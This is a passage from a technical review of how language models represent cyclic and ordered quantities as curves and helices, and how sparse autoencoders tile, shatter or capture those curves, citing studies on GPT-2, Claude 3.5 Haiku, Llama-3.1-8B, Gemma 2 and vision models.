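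This result depends on the limited number of dimensions. Vectors with 25,000 dimensions could reproduce the erased entries too, but vectors with 1,000 can capture only the strongest patterns in the whole table, which still place December near January.

A smaller experiment used only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again with the months' co-occurrences with each other erased. The seasonal words were enough to restore the months' calendar order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, because they have no seasonal pattern. With larger sets of helper words, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of their number, and it fell faster with seasonal words than with random ones.

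This is the study's best causal evidence, but it concerns word embeddings. Karkada and colleagues did not train a language model on altered text, so the link to language models is based on the similarity of the curves.

### Chords and stars

Storan and colleagues extend the argument beyond lines and loops to any set of words whose co-occurrences stay the same under some group of operations, such as rotations and reflections. The operations determine which wave-like patterns are possible, and their sizes depend on the text.

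Their musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 Bach chorales. Musicians can transpose a chord by up to eleven semitones, or invert it, which turns major chords into minor ones. If these operations leave the co-occurrences unchanged, the major and minor chords should lie on two interleaved circles in each plane. The symmetry explained 82% of the variance in the actual co-occurrences, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

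In the leading plane, one semitone moves a chord by 150 degrees, so C and C sharp are far apart. C and G are seven semitones apart, which makes 1,050 degrees. That is 30 degrees short of three full turns, so the two chords are close together. This arrangement is the circle of fifths, a standard diagram of related keys. The largest wave here is a fast one, rather than the slowest as it was for the months, because chords a fifth apart often occur together.

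The theory guarantees these circles in embeddings built from chord counts that have the symmetry. ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences, is a more informative case. Its activations matched the predicted positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. However, Storan and colleagues estimated the sizes and angles for this prediction from ChordBERT's own activations rather than deriving them from chord counts, so the test confirms only the symmetry.

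They also reanalysed the night-sky activations that Berdnikov and Liokumovich had collected. If similarity depends only on the angle between two objects in the sky, the slowest waves across the sky should form the sphere, and five faster waves should come next. In Mistral Large 2, a 123-billion-parameter model, the first four components were mostly the sphere and a direction that separates stars from constellations. The next four matched the faster waves. Five of the seven models had this ordering.

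The evidence from text is weaker for the sky. Storan and colleagues searched 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which co-occurrence was significantly related to closeness in the sky. Embeddings from these books matched true positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.55, compared with 0.22 for shuffled positions, but some match was likely because the books were chosen for this relationship. In the general Wikipedia sample, the correlation between co-occurrence and closeness was only 0.01, so the explanation works only if the models learned the sky mainly from specialised guides. In simulations, 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind produced a sphere as clear as the one in Mistral.

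### What distance along the curve means

Word statistics may explain why a curve forms, but not what the distance between two points on it means. Modell and colleagues start from a feature's possible values and the distances between them, such as the number of days between two dates. Their first hypothesis is that values and points on the curve correspond one to one, without jumps. If so, the curve has the same overall form as the feature however much it bends, so a cycle becomes a loop and an interval becomes an arc.

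Their second hypothesis concerns nearby values only. It holds that the cosine similarity of two points is a function g of the squared distance d² between their values, and that it falls as d² grows from zero. Two vectors of length 1 with cosine similarity c are √(2 − 2c) apart. For a small d, c is about 1 + g′(0)d², where g′(0) is the slope of g at zero, so the points are about

√(−2g′(0)) × d

apart. The factor is the same everywhere on the curve. Adding up many small steps therefore makes the length of any path along the curve proportional to the distance between the values. A straight line through activation space has no such guarantee, because it cuts across the bends.

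To test this, Modell and colleagues measured path lengths using the neighbour links described earlier. For dates in an OpenAI text-embedding model, path length correlated at 0.97 with the number of days between dates, counted around the year. Colour names from the same model formed a loop in the order of the colour wheel, but the distances between them matched the wheel less closely.

The same method had put the twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small in order, but they were unevenly spaced, with recent years further apart than early ones. Modell and colleagues replaced each year with log(2019 − year), since GPT-2 came out in 2019, and the correlation with path length rose to 0.99. On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times the step from 1900 to 1901. They chose the scale after even spacing had failed and tested it on the same hundred years, so the fit is weaker evidence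 than a successful prediction. The result resembles Li and colleagues' finding that, in some models, judgments about years depend on their distance from the present.

The uneven spacing of GPT-2's years also conflicts with strict translation symmetry, which would make every one-year step equally long. The symmetry can therefore only be approximate.

The exponential similarity that fits the Wikipedia counts also leaves the curve without a definite length. The similarity has a sharp peak at zero, so the distance between nearby points grows with √d instead of d. Halving the steps along the curve doubles their number but shortens each by only 29%, so the measured length keeps growing as the steps get smaller. Keeping only the slowest waves smooths the curve and gives it a definite length. This may be one reason why Modell and colleagues had to reduce the text embeddings to a few components before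 the distances fitted. Their own explanation is that the discarded components contain real structure, because similarity in meaning involves more than distance on a calendar or colour wheel.

### Smooth similarity needs few waves

Song and Zhong prove a related result that doesn't require translation symmetry. They take the table of cosine similarities between the position parts of a model's activations, and measure how abruptly its entries change from one position to the next. Using only k slow cosine waves, one can reproduce the table with an error of at most

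6/(8k)ᵐ × (roughness of order m)

where roughness of order m measures the largest repeated change in the table, with m counting the repetitions. For m = 2, doubling the number of waves cuts the bound to a quarter. If neighbouring positions have similar vectors and the similarity changes gently, a few slow waves must therefore be enough.

GPT-2 fits this well, since waves up to the third frequency account for 95.4% of its table. If the similarities between positions are smooth, the theorem explains why GPT-2's position helix occupies so few dimensions, but it doesn't explain why training makes those similarities smooth.

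### The same waves from a random walk

Because so little is needed to produce waves, finding them in a PCA plot is weak evidence of anything more specific. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied points that start at the origin and move by an independent random step each time. Nothing in this process repeats. In a space with far more dimensions than steps, its principal components are nevertheless cosine waves, and component k holds a share of the variance equal to

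6/(π²k²)

The first component is half a wave and the second is a full wave, so plotting them against each other gives an arch or horseshoe. A simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions followed the predicted curves closely.

The formula gives a baseline for the low dimension that researchers report for real models.

| Components | Variance in a random walk | Variance in a model |
|---|---|---|
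| 3 | 83% | About 90% (GPT-2 small's position embeddings) |
| 6 | 91% | 95% (character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku) |

Three components would also explain over 80% of the variance in a random walk, enough to pass the common threshold. So when a few components explain most of the variance, this shows little more than that neighbouring values have similar vectors.

The result also limits what the Wikipedia curve for years can show. As σ grows and similarity fades very slowly, Karkada and colleagues' formulas for an open interval turn into those for a random walk, with the same frequencies and relative variances. Their match on years therefore supports the idea that similarity declines gradually with time, but it can't distinguish their account from other processes with that property. The years are still in order, since neighbours are closest in a random walk too, but the match doesn't imply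 that each bend or wave has a separate meaning or use.

Neuroscientists have encountered the same problem. Shinn showed that PCA can produce "phantom oscillations" from signals that don't oscillate. Smoothness over time or space is enough to cause them, and so are small shifts between otherwise similar signals. In a commentary on this work, *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) add that very different data can have identical principal components. For example, a set of points that traces the outline of a dinosaur has the same components as a featureless cloud.

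### Checks that go beyond the plot

A closed loop of months is better evidence than an arch of years. The ends of a random walk are far apart, and its components all have different variances, whereas a circle needs two with equal variance. For the loop to close, December must be similar to January. Gradual drift also doesn't explain the periods of 2, 5 and 10 in number representations, because it would not bring 7, 17 and 27 together.

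Comparing the vectors directly avoids PCA. In a random walk, similarity to a given point falls with distance along the walk and, once negative, stays negative. A random walk therefore doesn't explain the ringing in Haiku's character counts or the oscillating similarity of GPT-2's position embeddings. Sines and cosines also describe Haiku's curve almost as well as its principal components do, but this is little evidence against a random walk, because the same would be true of one.

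Storan and colleagues found that months matched their predicted positions with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. This confirms the order of the months. But shuffling, a common control, also destroys the similarity between neighbours, so it can't show whether a pattern reflects anything more than smoothness. A random walk with the same number of points would be a stricter control.

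In *From Neurons to Neutrons*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) ran several checks on a small network that predicts properties of atomic nuclei. Its vectors for the numbers of protons and neutrons form a helix. They first kept only the leading components and set the rest to zero, and the network kept most of its accuracy. This shows that the network relies on those dimensions, but it doesn't show that the shape within them matters. They also looked for patterns that smoothness alone would not produce, and found that the network separated even numbers from odd ones.

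In their most informative check, they fitted a helix to the vectors and then changed its dimensions. Stretching it along its axis shifted the predicted binding energies by a constant amount, and widening it made the predictions curve downward more sharply. These effects link the shape to the output, which a plot alone cannot do. The weekday swaps in Mistral and the changes to Haiku's character count are similar interventions, although neither altered the shape of the curve. Neither Karkada and colleagues nor Modell and colleagues intervened on their year curves, where the random-walk explanation is hardest to rule out.

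## How a sparse autoencoder divides GPT-2's positions into ranges

Ten latents cover the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, each active over its own range. GPT-2 small, before its first layer has run, is the simplest place to see how a sparse autoencoder (SAE) divides up a curve like this. Each activation there is exactly a token vector plus a position embedding, so researchers know in advance what the SAE should find. Much larger SAEs may divide common curves among so many latents that they miss rarer features.

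### About 50 latents for position

In 2024 Chughtai and Lau spent a few days examining an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on these sums from texts of 128 tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so there are only about 6.4 million combinations of token and position, few enough to compute every latent's activity on all of them. To find the latents that encode position, they averaged each latent's activity over all tokens at each position and took the highest average as its score.

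The scores fell steeply, and only about 50 latents stood out. Their activity hardly changed with the token, while other latents responded to tokens and hardly changed with position. The SAE had therefore separated the token and position parts of the sum almost completely. Chughtai and Lau did not expect this to hold in later layers, where attention mixes position with meaning.

Most of the position latents cover a range of neighbouring positions, and together they cover all 128. The first few positions each have their own latent, and some have several. This fits the embeddings, which are further apart at the start of the text than along the rest of the helix. The embeddings of later neighbouring positions are so similar that separate latents for them would point in almost the same direction, and Chughtai and Lau suggest that the sparsity penalty discourages this.

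### From a wave to a bump

An SAE computes a latent's activity by taking a weighted sum of the activation's entries, adding a constant, and setting any negative result to zero. On a helix, a weighted sum of the coordinates is a wave plus a steady slope. Chughtai and Lau found that the position latents' values look like sine waves before negative results are set to zero. The constant is negative and lowers the wave so that only its peak is above zero.

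For example, suppose that a latent's value at position t before the cut-off is

cos(2π(t − 60)/400) − 0.99

Within the 128 training positions, this is positive only from position 51 to 69, so the latent appears to detect that range. But the wave has a period of 400, so the latent would also be active from 451 to 469. Training can't correct this because those positions never occur in the training data.

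The real SAE fails in a similar way on longer texts. Beyond position 128, latents for early positions become active again, and no latents exist for the new positions. Latents for tokens also become unreliable. For example, one that normally activates on arrows such as "->" activated on the token "leep" late in the text. The reconstruction error was larger than it would be for a random vector of similar length. SAEs trained on Pythia, which has no position embeddings, don't seem to have this problem.

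Even within the first 128 positions, the latents give an incomplete description. Chughtai and Lau point out that a list of labels such as "positions 51 to 69" loses the geometry, even if every label is accurate. The labels would be just as accurate if the latents' directions were all perpendicular and there were no helix. The directions themselves preserve the shape, but a reader wouldn't understand it from a table of 50 vectors with 768 entries each. Chughtai and Lau note that the same is true of the latents for weekdays.

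### One active latent or two

A circle of radius 1 shows what an SAE gains by adding latents to a curve. Suppose that n latents point in evenly spaced directions, and the SAE represents each point by the nearest one. No point is more than π/n radians from a latent, and the mean squared error is about

(π/n)²/3

Doubling the number of latents therefore cuts the error to a quarter, but some error always remains.

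If two latents can be active at once, four latents pointing right, up, left and down are enough to rebuild the circle exactly. For example, a point at 30 degrees is 0.87 of "right" plus 0.50 of "up". The table compares the two schemes. Its last column gives the sum of the two activities, averaged over the circle, when the SAE uses the two latents on either side of each point.

| Latents on the circle | Error with one active | Error with two active | Average sum of the two activities |
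|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 10 | 0.033 | 0 | 1.03 |
| 50 | 0.0013 | 0 | 1.001 |

The last column shows why an SAE with a penalty on summed activities might still use more than four latents. With only four, reconstructing a point at 45 degrees takes an activity of 0.71 from each of the two neighbouring latents, a total of 1.41, whereas a latent pointing straight at it would need an activity of only 1. Extra latents can thus lower the training loss even when the reconstruction is already perfect. In an SAE that limits the number of active latents, extra latents help for a different reason. Using one latent for the circle instead of two allows another to represent something else in the same activation.

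### When common curves crowd out rare features

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, ask what happens when an SAE has many features to cover and a fixed number of latents. They assume that each latent serves only one feature and that the features occupy perpendicular subspaces. The loss is then a sum over features:

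loss = Σ pᵢ L(nᵢ), where Σ nᵢ = N

Here pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, L(nᵢ) is the loss remaining on that feature, and N is the total number of latents. Training the SAE then amounts to dividing the N latents among the features.

If every feature is either present or absent, one latent is enough for each. The best SAE with N latents then has one for each of the N most common features, and a larger SAE finds more features. But if a feature is a manifold, a second, tenth or hundredth latent may still reduce the loss on it.

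To work out when this becomes a problem, Michaud and colleagues assume that the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on each feature is proportional to 1/n^β. A large α means that features quickly become rare. A small β means that each added latent brings only a small gain, but the gains continue for a long time. The best number of latents for feature i is then proportional to

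1/i^((1+α)/(1+β))

If α is smaller than β, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), so the share of latents that represent new features shrinks towards zero. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. The most common feature takes about a third of all latents, however large the SAE is.

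One manifold can be enough to cause this. In a simulation where just the most common feature was a manifold and each of the others needed one latent, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. The other 97 million latents represented the manifold.

### Hollow spheres and varying strength

The danger therefore depends on how the loss on real manifolds falls as latents are added. Michaud and colleagues studied this by training small SAEs on artificial shapes. On a circle of radius 1, the latents covered shorter arcs as more were added, and the loss kept falling slightly until there were dozens. On hollow spheres in more dimensions, the loss was still falling at 10,000 latents. For spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was only about 0.05.

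When the distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2, the loss instead stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, or four for a circle. These four are the "right, up, left, down" latents of the exact solution. A second type of SAE gave the same result.

The cut-off at zero may explain why varying distance makes tiling harder. For example, a latent might subtract 0.9 from a point's coordinate along the latent's direction. It would then be active within 26 degrees of that direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. A fixed constant therefore can't confine the latent to the same arc at every radius.

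GPT-2's position embeddings resemble the hollow shapes, because a given position always adds the same vector at the same strength. The weekday circles are closer to the second case, because their radius varies with how strongly the feature is present. Michaud and colleagues consider varying strength more realistic and say this result is probably the strongest argument against the danger. But Bhalla and colleagues found that SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B spread curves over far more latents than the curves have dimensions, so the toy result may not hold in trained models.

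### Are real SAEs in this regime?

To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two public SAEs for Gemma 2 by how often they are active. Frequency fell as rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other, which they took to mean that α is roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their own model the exponent is −(1 + α), so these slopes would make α negative and put both SAEs on the safe side for any positive β. Either way, the estimate assumes one latent per feature, and tiling would violate that assumption.

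They also looked for tiling directly. If thousands of latents covered one low-dimensional manifold, many would point in almost the same direction as their nearest neighbour. In SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, few did. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. In the one SAE they examined more closely, all of these neighbours were dead: they did not activate on any of more than 250 million tokens.

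This is good evidence against very dense tiling of circles and other simple curves, but not against coarser tiling. Evenly spaced latents on a circle reach a similarity of 0.97 with their neighbours only when there are about 26 of them. With ten latents, the similarity would be 0.81, which would not stand out. Manifolds with more dimensions could hold many more latents without any two being as close as 0.97.

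A large number of latents for one feature doesn't prove that the feature is curved, either. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment by Makelov and co-authors on data with two features, each a round cloud of points in 100 dimensions. A random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two latents. In another case the survey describes, an SAE trained only to reconstruct activations used 593 latents for one straight direction that had no effect on the output after the first token, while an SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two.

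The second case shows that latents can accumulate on common structure in a real model, but it does not show that curves cause the accumulation. Michaud and colleagues do not settle whether real SAEs are in the harmful regime, because nobody knows the true frequencies of features or the shapes of most manifolds.

### The error that remains

Even very large SAEs don't rebuild activations perfectly. Gao and colleagues, who trained the 16-million-latent SAE on GPT-4, found that the error was best described by a term that shrinks as latents are added plus a constant that does not. Researchers call the unexplained part "dark matter". For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* gives the fitted share of unexplained variance as

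0.186 + 2.708/N^0.317

According to this formula, an SAE with about 16,000 latents leaves 31% of the variance unexplained, and one with a million leaves 22%. An infinitely large SAE would still leave 18.6%, although that figure is an extrapolation far beyond any SAE that researchers have trained.

Gao and colleagues suspected that activations contain an unstructured part, similar to random noise, that no sparse dictionary can capture efficiently. When they trained SAEs on pure noise, using ten times as many latents reduced the error by only about 9%, compared with about 45% on GPT-2 small's activations.

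In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the reconstruction error of SAEs in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. A linear map from the activation predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the error vector, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

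They then split the error into a linear part, which the linear map could predict, and a nonlinear part, which it could not. The linear part shrank as SAEs grew. With the number of active latents held fixed, the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant in the two middle layers they studied most closely, but fell somewhat in other layers. New SAEs trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for those trained on the linear part.

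Engels and colleagues propose three sources for the error: features the SAE has not yet learned, a dense component that no small set of directions can capture, and mistakes the SAE introduces. They suspect the nonlinear part of the error consists mostly of those mistakes. None of the three is specific to curves.

If tiled curves contribute, most of their error should be in the nonlinear part. On the circle with one active latent, the error is zero at each latent and points in opposite directions on either side of it. With ten latents, this pattern repeats ten times per turn, while any linear function of the point's coordinates completes only one cycle, so a linear map would predict less than 1% of the error's variance. But the tiling error also falls to a quarter when the number of latents on the circle doubles. A nonlinear error that stays constant as SAEs grow therefore doesn't seem to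 come from curves that gain latents in larger SAEs, though it could come from curves that get the same number of latents in SAEs of every size.

### Does curvature predict the error?

The most direct later evidence comes from *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026). They measured the error of 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and estimated how quickly it falls with SAE size in each layer. They then compared these rates with the geometry of each layer's activations, including intrinsic dimension and curvature, measured by how far small neighbourhoods of activations depart from a flat plane.

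In the 9B model, curvature alone explained 93% of the variation in the rate across layers, and 87% when each layer was predicted from the others. Intrinsic dimension alone explained 81% and 74%. Together, they predicted held-out blocks of neighbouring layers better than any formula based only on a layer's depth. However, most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, and the larger SAEs had different amounts of training. The geometric measures also rise and fall together, so these data can't separate their effects.

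To separate them, Zaher and colleagues trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds whose intrinsic dimension and curvature varied independently. The table shows the R² of each prediction for manifolds with an intrinsic dimension of 7 or more.

| Predicted quantity | Intrinsic dimension alone | Curvature alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the error falls with SAE size | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.90 |
| Error of the largest SAE | 0.23 | 0.51 | 0.76 |

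The SAEs reconstructed flat manifolds almost perfectly, so curvature can cause error in SAEs of ordinary size. But the artificial manifolds had intrinsic dimensions from 4 to 16. Positions, months and character counts have an intrinsic dimension of 1 and need far fewer latents, so the experiment provides little evidence about them.

Curvature may explain the constant in the scaling formula. Zaher and colleagues could estimate this constant in only three layers of each model, those with SAEs of at least three sizes. In both models, the layers with higher curvature and intrinsic dimension had higher constants. Three layers can be ordered in six ways, so a match in both models would happen by chance about once in 36 times. Zaher and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

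The circle shows that curvature doesn't always leave an error that remains however many latents are added. With one active latent, the error approaches zero as latents are added, and with two it is zero from the start. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* says more generally that curved features may need more latents for a closer approximation, but that curvature alone doesn't show that the error has a limit above zero.

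Nobody has yet measured how much of an SAE's error comes from curved features. Zaher and colleagues measured the curvature of all of a layer's activations together, which doesn't show how much of the error comes from any one feature. Researchers could measure this for a known curve by calculating how much of the SAE's error lies in the curve's subspace. GPT-2's positions would be an easy place to start, because the position part of every activation is known exactly.

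## Years, weekdays and temperatures in Llama-3.1-8B: what sparse autoencoders do to curves

GPT-2 adds a vector from a table for each position, but language models have no such table for years, weekdays or temperatures. Bhalla and colleagues studied how sparse autoencoders (SAEs) represent these quantities in Llama-3.1-8B. They found that SAEs preserve the shapes of the curves these quantities form, but use far more latents for each curve than it has dimensions. They also tested a way to recombine these latents, and other researchers have since built dictionaries meant to keep each curve whole.

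### Capture, shattering and dilution

Let k be a curve's embedding dimension (2 for a circle, 3 for a helix). An SAE can represent the curve in three ways.

In capture, a fixed group of at most k latents reconstructs every point on the curve to within a small error. These latents act as coordinates, and their activations vary along the curve. In shattering, each latent is active only on its own patch of the curve. In dilution, several latents are active at every point, and the active set changes gradually along the curve. Each region has more latents than it needs, and no group of k latents reconstructs the whole curve.

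| Outcome | Latents used for the curve | Active at any one point | Do pairs of them fire together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | About k | The whole group | Yes |
| Shattering | Many more than k | One or a few | Rarely |
| Dilution | Many more than k | A changing, overlapping subset | Some pairs do and others don't |

Shattering and dilution are both forms of tiling. An SAE can reconstruct activations well in all three cases, so you can't tell from its reconstruction error which one has occurred.

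Bhalla and colleagues prove that an SAE that reconstructs a curve well also captures it if the dictionary meets two conditions. It must contain k latents whose directions span exactly the curve's k-dimensional space. The absolute cosine similarity between any two latents in the dictionary must also be below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a helix. If the SAE then reconstructs every point on the curve with an error of at most λ, those k latents alone reconstruct each point with an error of at most a constant times λ.

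These conditions rule out most of the arrangements of latents that make tiling possible. For example, ten latents spaced evenly around a circle are far too similar to their neighbours to meet them. The theorem also assumes that the right k latents exist, so it doesn't show that training will find them.

The proof replaces the SAE's encoder with an idealised search that allows negative latent activations. Ordinary SAEs allow only non-negative activations, so two perpendicular latents can reconstruct only the quarter of a circle between them. An ordinary SAE needs at least k + 1 latents to reach every direction in a k-dimensional space, slightly more than the definition of capture allows.

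### Forty-eight known shapes

To see when each outcome occurs, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial activations from 48 manifolds, six of each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori (doughnut surfaces), Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They rescaled the manifolds to the same overall size and placed each in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, plus a tiny amount of noise.

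They trained SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these sums, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active at once. For each manifold, they picked the few latents whose directions best explained its true contribution and measured the R² of the reconstruction from those latents alone. An R² near 1 would indicate that those few latents captured the manifold.

When very few latents were active, the SAEs broke the manifolds into fragments, and a single latent was often active for several unrelated manifolds. With a moderate number of active latents, small groups of latents each captured a single manifold. With many, the SAEs spread each manifold across redundant latents.

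The best number of active latents is less clear. Reconstruction from k latents was most accurate with about four active latents, but the clearest groups of related latents appeared with 8 to 16. The larger range is easier to explain because the manifolds have 2.6 dimensions on average, so reconstructing four of them exactly takes ten or eleven coordinates.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary of the study, places dilution between shattering and capture instead of at the far end because it orders the outcomes by how many points on a manifold share the same latents. The experiment orders them by the number of active latents.

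### Real curves, many latents

For the test on Llama-3.1-8B, Bhalla and colleagues used activations from layer 19 at the last token of short prompts. The prompts included 150 temperatures, 99 ages, 199 years, about 900 colours, and weekdays at various times of day. The researchers describe the years as a helix, the weekdays as a circle, and the temperatures and ages as lines.

They trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens of text. As described earlier, the standard design penalizes the summed activities of the latents, and TopK fixes the number of active latents. BatchTopK fixes only the average number active per token across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

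The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents, and all but the standard ones had a target of 64, 128 or 256 active at once. The main analysis used only the 16 of the 25 SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance in the activations.

None of the designs achieved compact capture. As more latents contributed to the reconstruction of a manifold, the variance explained kept rising, and it levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. The fact that latent activations can't be negative can explain one extra latent per manifold, but not an excess this large. Some of the latents may represent other variables in the prompts, such as the time of day in the weekday prompts.

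Individual latents covered overlapping regions. In Goodfire's temperature example, a latent labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end of the curve and a latent for extreme heat is active at the other. This pair alone is weak evidence that latents tile the curve, because an SAE with non-negative activations needs two opposite latents even for a straight line centred on zero. The weekday plots are clearer evidence. When the researchers coloured the space around the weekday circle by the most active latent, different days fell in different latents' regions. The boundaries between regions depended on the SAE's design.

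For the years, most of the SAEs had latents for decades and latents that fired every ten years, following the last digit. Tokenization probably explains part of this. Llama 3 has no token with more than three digits, so it splits 1985 into "198" and "5", and the final activation is the one at "5". A latent that fires for 1965, 1975 and 1985 may therefore encode little more than that token. It could also cover a single region of activation space, since years that share a last digit are close together on a wide helix with a period of ten.

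SAEs of different designs had quite different latents but responded to the curves in largely similar ways. When Bhalla and colleagues matched latents by direction, the match between SAEs was weak, and comparing activity on random text improved it only slightly. But on inputs from a single manifold, the patterns of activity matched closely. Researchers have criticised SAEs because repeated training runs produce different dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that tiling could cause some of this instability, since there are many equally good ways to divide up a curve.

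### Putting the pieces back together

If an SAE divides a curve among many latents, a researcher has to work out which latents belong together. Engels and colleagues found the weekday circles by grouping latents with similar directions, but similar directions are not a reliable sign that latents belong to one manifold. Two latents that capture a circle may be perpendicular, and latents at opposite ends of a tiled curve may point in very different directions.

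Bhalla and colleagues instead used which latents fire together. They recorded each latent i as sᵢ = 1 when active and −1 when inactive, then fitted an Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ + Σ hᵢ sᵢ)

hᵢ accounts for how often latent i is active. The coupling Jᵢⱼ is positive if latents i and j tend to fire together, and negative if they tend not to fire together, after controlling for the other latents.

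This adjustment matters because a simple correlation can have an indirect cause. Suppose latents for temperature and rainfall often fire together because both occur in weather reports. If a third latent marks weather reports, it can explain the correlation, leaving the coupling between the first two close to zero.

The method then groups latents with strong couplings of either sign. Negative couplings are included because the latents of a shattered curve exclude one another. For example, if the "Monday" latent is active, the "Thursday" latent usually isn't. Finally, the method applies PCA to each group's activity and keeps the groups in which a few dimensions account for most of the variance.

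Researchers compared five ways of measuring whether latents belong together, using the three most important latents for each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperature). Ising couplings and a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is, separated the manifolds most clearly. Similarity of direction and ordinary correlation failed to separate them. The test used only nine latents, which the researchers had chosen using labels, and it doesn't show that the Ising model is better than the simpler measure.

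Without labels, the method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias from one SAE. It also found a group the researchers had not been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific text. The researchers do not report how many groups failed to form a manifold. They warn that dilution blurs the groups because it mixes positive and negative couplings in no clear pattern, and they call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution".

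Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), however, mention in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* that they tried correlations and Ising-style couplings on SAEs for vision models "without great success".

### Why Haiku's ten latents look tidier

The ten latents for character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku look much more orderly than those for years in Llama. By Bhalla and colleagues' definitions, though, this is closer to shattering, with some overlap between neighbours. It isn't capture, because usually only two latents are active at a time and the pair changes along the curve.

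Part of the difference may come from how researchers chose the latents. Gurnee and colleagues chose ten that follow the count smoothly, although the dictionary also had latents that depend on line width or closeness to the end of the line. Bhalla and colleagues added whichever latents explained the most remaining variance, so their total could include less orderly latents like these. The Haiku study also compared the latents with average activations, which leave out variation unrelated to the count.

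Years also differ from character counts in that they appear in the text as digits, which may lead an SAE to learn latents for digits as well as decades. No token supplies the last digit of a character count.

The model is a less likely explanation, since Sinii and Balagansky found similar count latents in Llama-3.1-8B. Dictionary size isn't an obvious explanation either. Haiku's dictionary had 10 million latents, at least 150 times as many as the Llama SAEs, and the scaling theory of tiling predicts that a larger dictionary would use more latents for a common curve, not fewer. A direct comparison would apply the same measure of capture to years and character counts in one SAE.

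### Dictionaries built from blocks

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, change the dictionary instead of regrouping its latents afterwards. Their block-sparse featurizer divides the dictionary into blocks of b directions, typically two to four. It reconstructs an activation as

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g

where D_g contains the directions of block g, and z_g lists the activation's b coordinates along them. The sum includes only a few blocks.

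In the simplest version, the method computes the length of z_g for every block and keeps the blocks with the greatest lengths. It doesn't limit how many coordinates are active within a block, and coordinates can be negative. For example, a block with the directions "right" and "up" can represent a circle of radius 1. The point at 30 degrees has coordinates (0.87, 0.50), and the opposite point has (−0.87, −0.50). Both have length 1, so the method selects the same block for both, and the coordinates give the position on the circle. An ordinary SAE would need several latents to represent the same circle.

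A second version makes the directions within each block perpendicular and uses the same directions for encoding and decoding. A third subtracts a fixed amount from every block's length and drops any block whose length reaches zero.

In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun tested the three versions of the method on sums of known manifolds, similar to those in the Llama study. They matched each manifold to one block and measured how well the block reconstructed it. R² was between 0.93 and 0.97 for the three versions and 0.53 for an SAE, even though the test let the SAE use its best directions for each manifold. But the data were sums of manifolds in low-dimensional subspaces, as the method assumes, so the test shows only that the method works when its assumption is true.

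The correct decomposition of real activations is unknown. For DINOv3, a vision model from Meta, Fel and colleagues instead counted the bits needed to describe an activation to a given accuracy. Blocks reduce this number because one label identifies several directions. For example, specifying which 16 of 8,192 blocks are active takes about 164 bits, compared with about 664 bits for 64 of 32,768 separate latents. The total description was shortest with blocks of two to four dimensions. When blocks could have up to 16 dimensions, they still used only about three on average.

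Their closest parallel to the curves in language models comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. Earlier studies had found neurons and SAE latents that each respond to curved lines at a narrow range of orientations, whereas a single block responded to every orientation. As the orientation turned through a full circle, the block's coordinates traced loops that went round once, twice and three times. These loops accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance, respectively. The Fourier features for numbers have the same kind of structure.

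In DINOv3, the researchers also found one block whose length followed the amount of sunlight on 12 computer-generated objects, regardless of the object, and another whose length followed the size of the shadows. These are weaker evidence for multidimensional features, because a single latent's activity could also follow brightness.

Fel and colleagues did not test the method on a language model. They suspect it would fit language poorly if applied directly, because language may have hierarchical or time-dependent structure that independent blocks don't represent.

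### Blocks can split too

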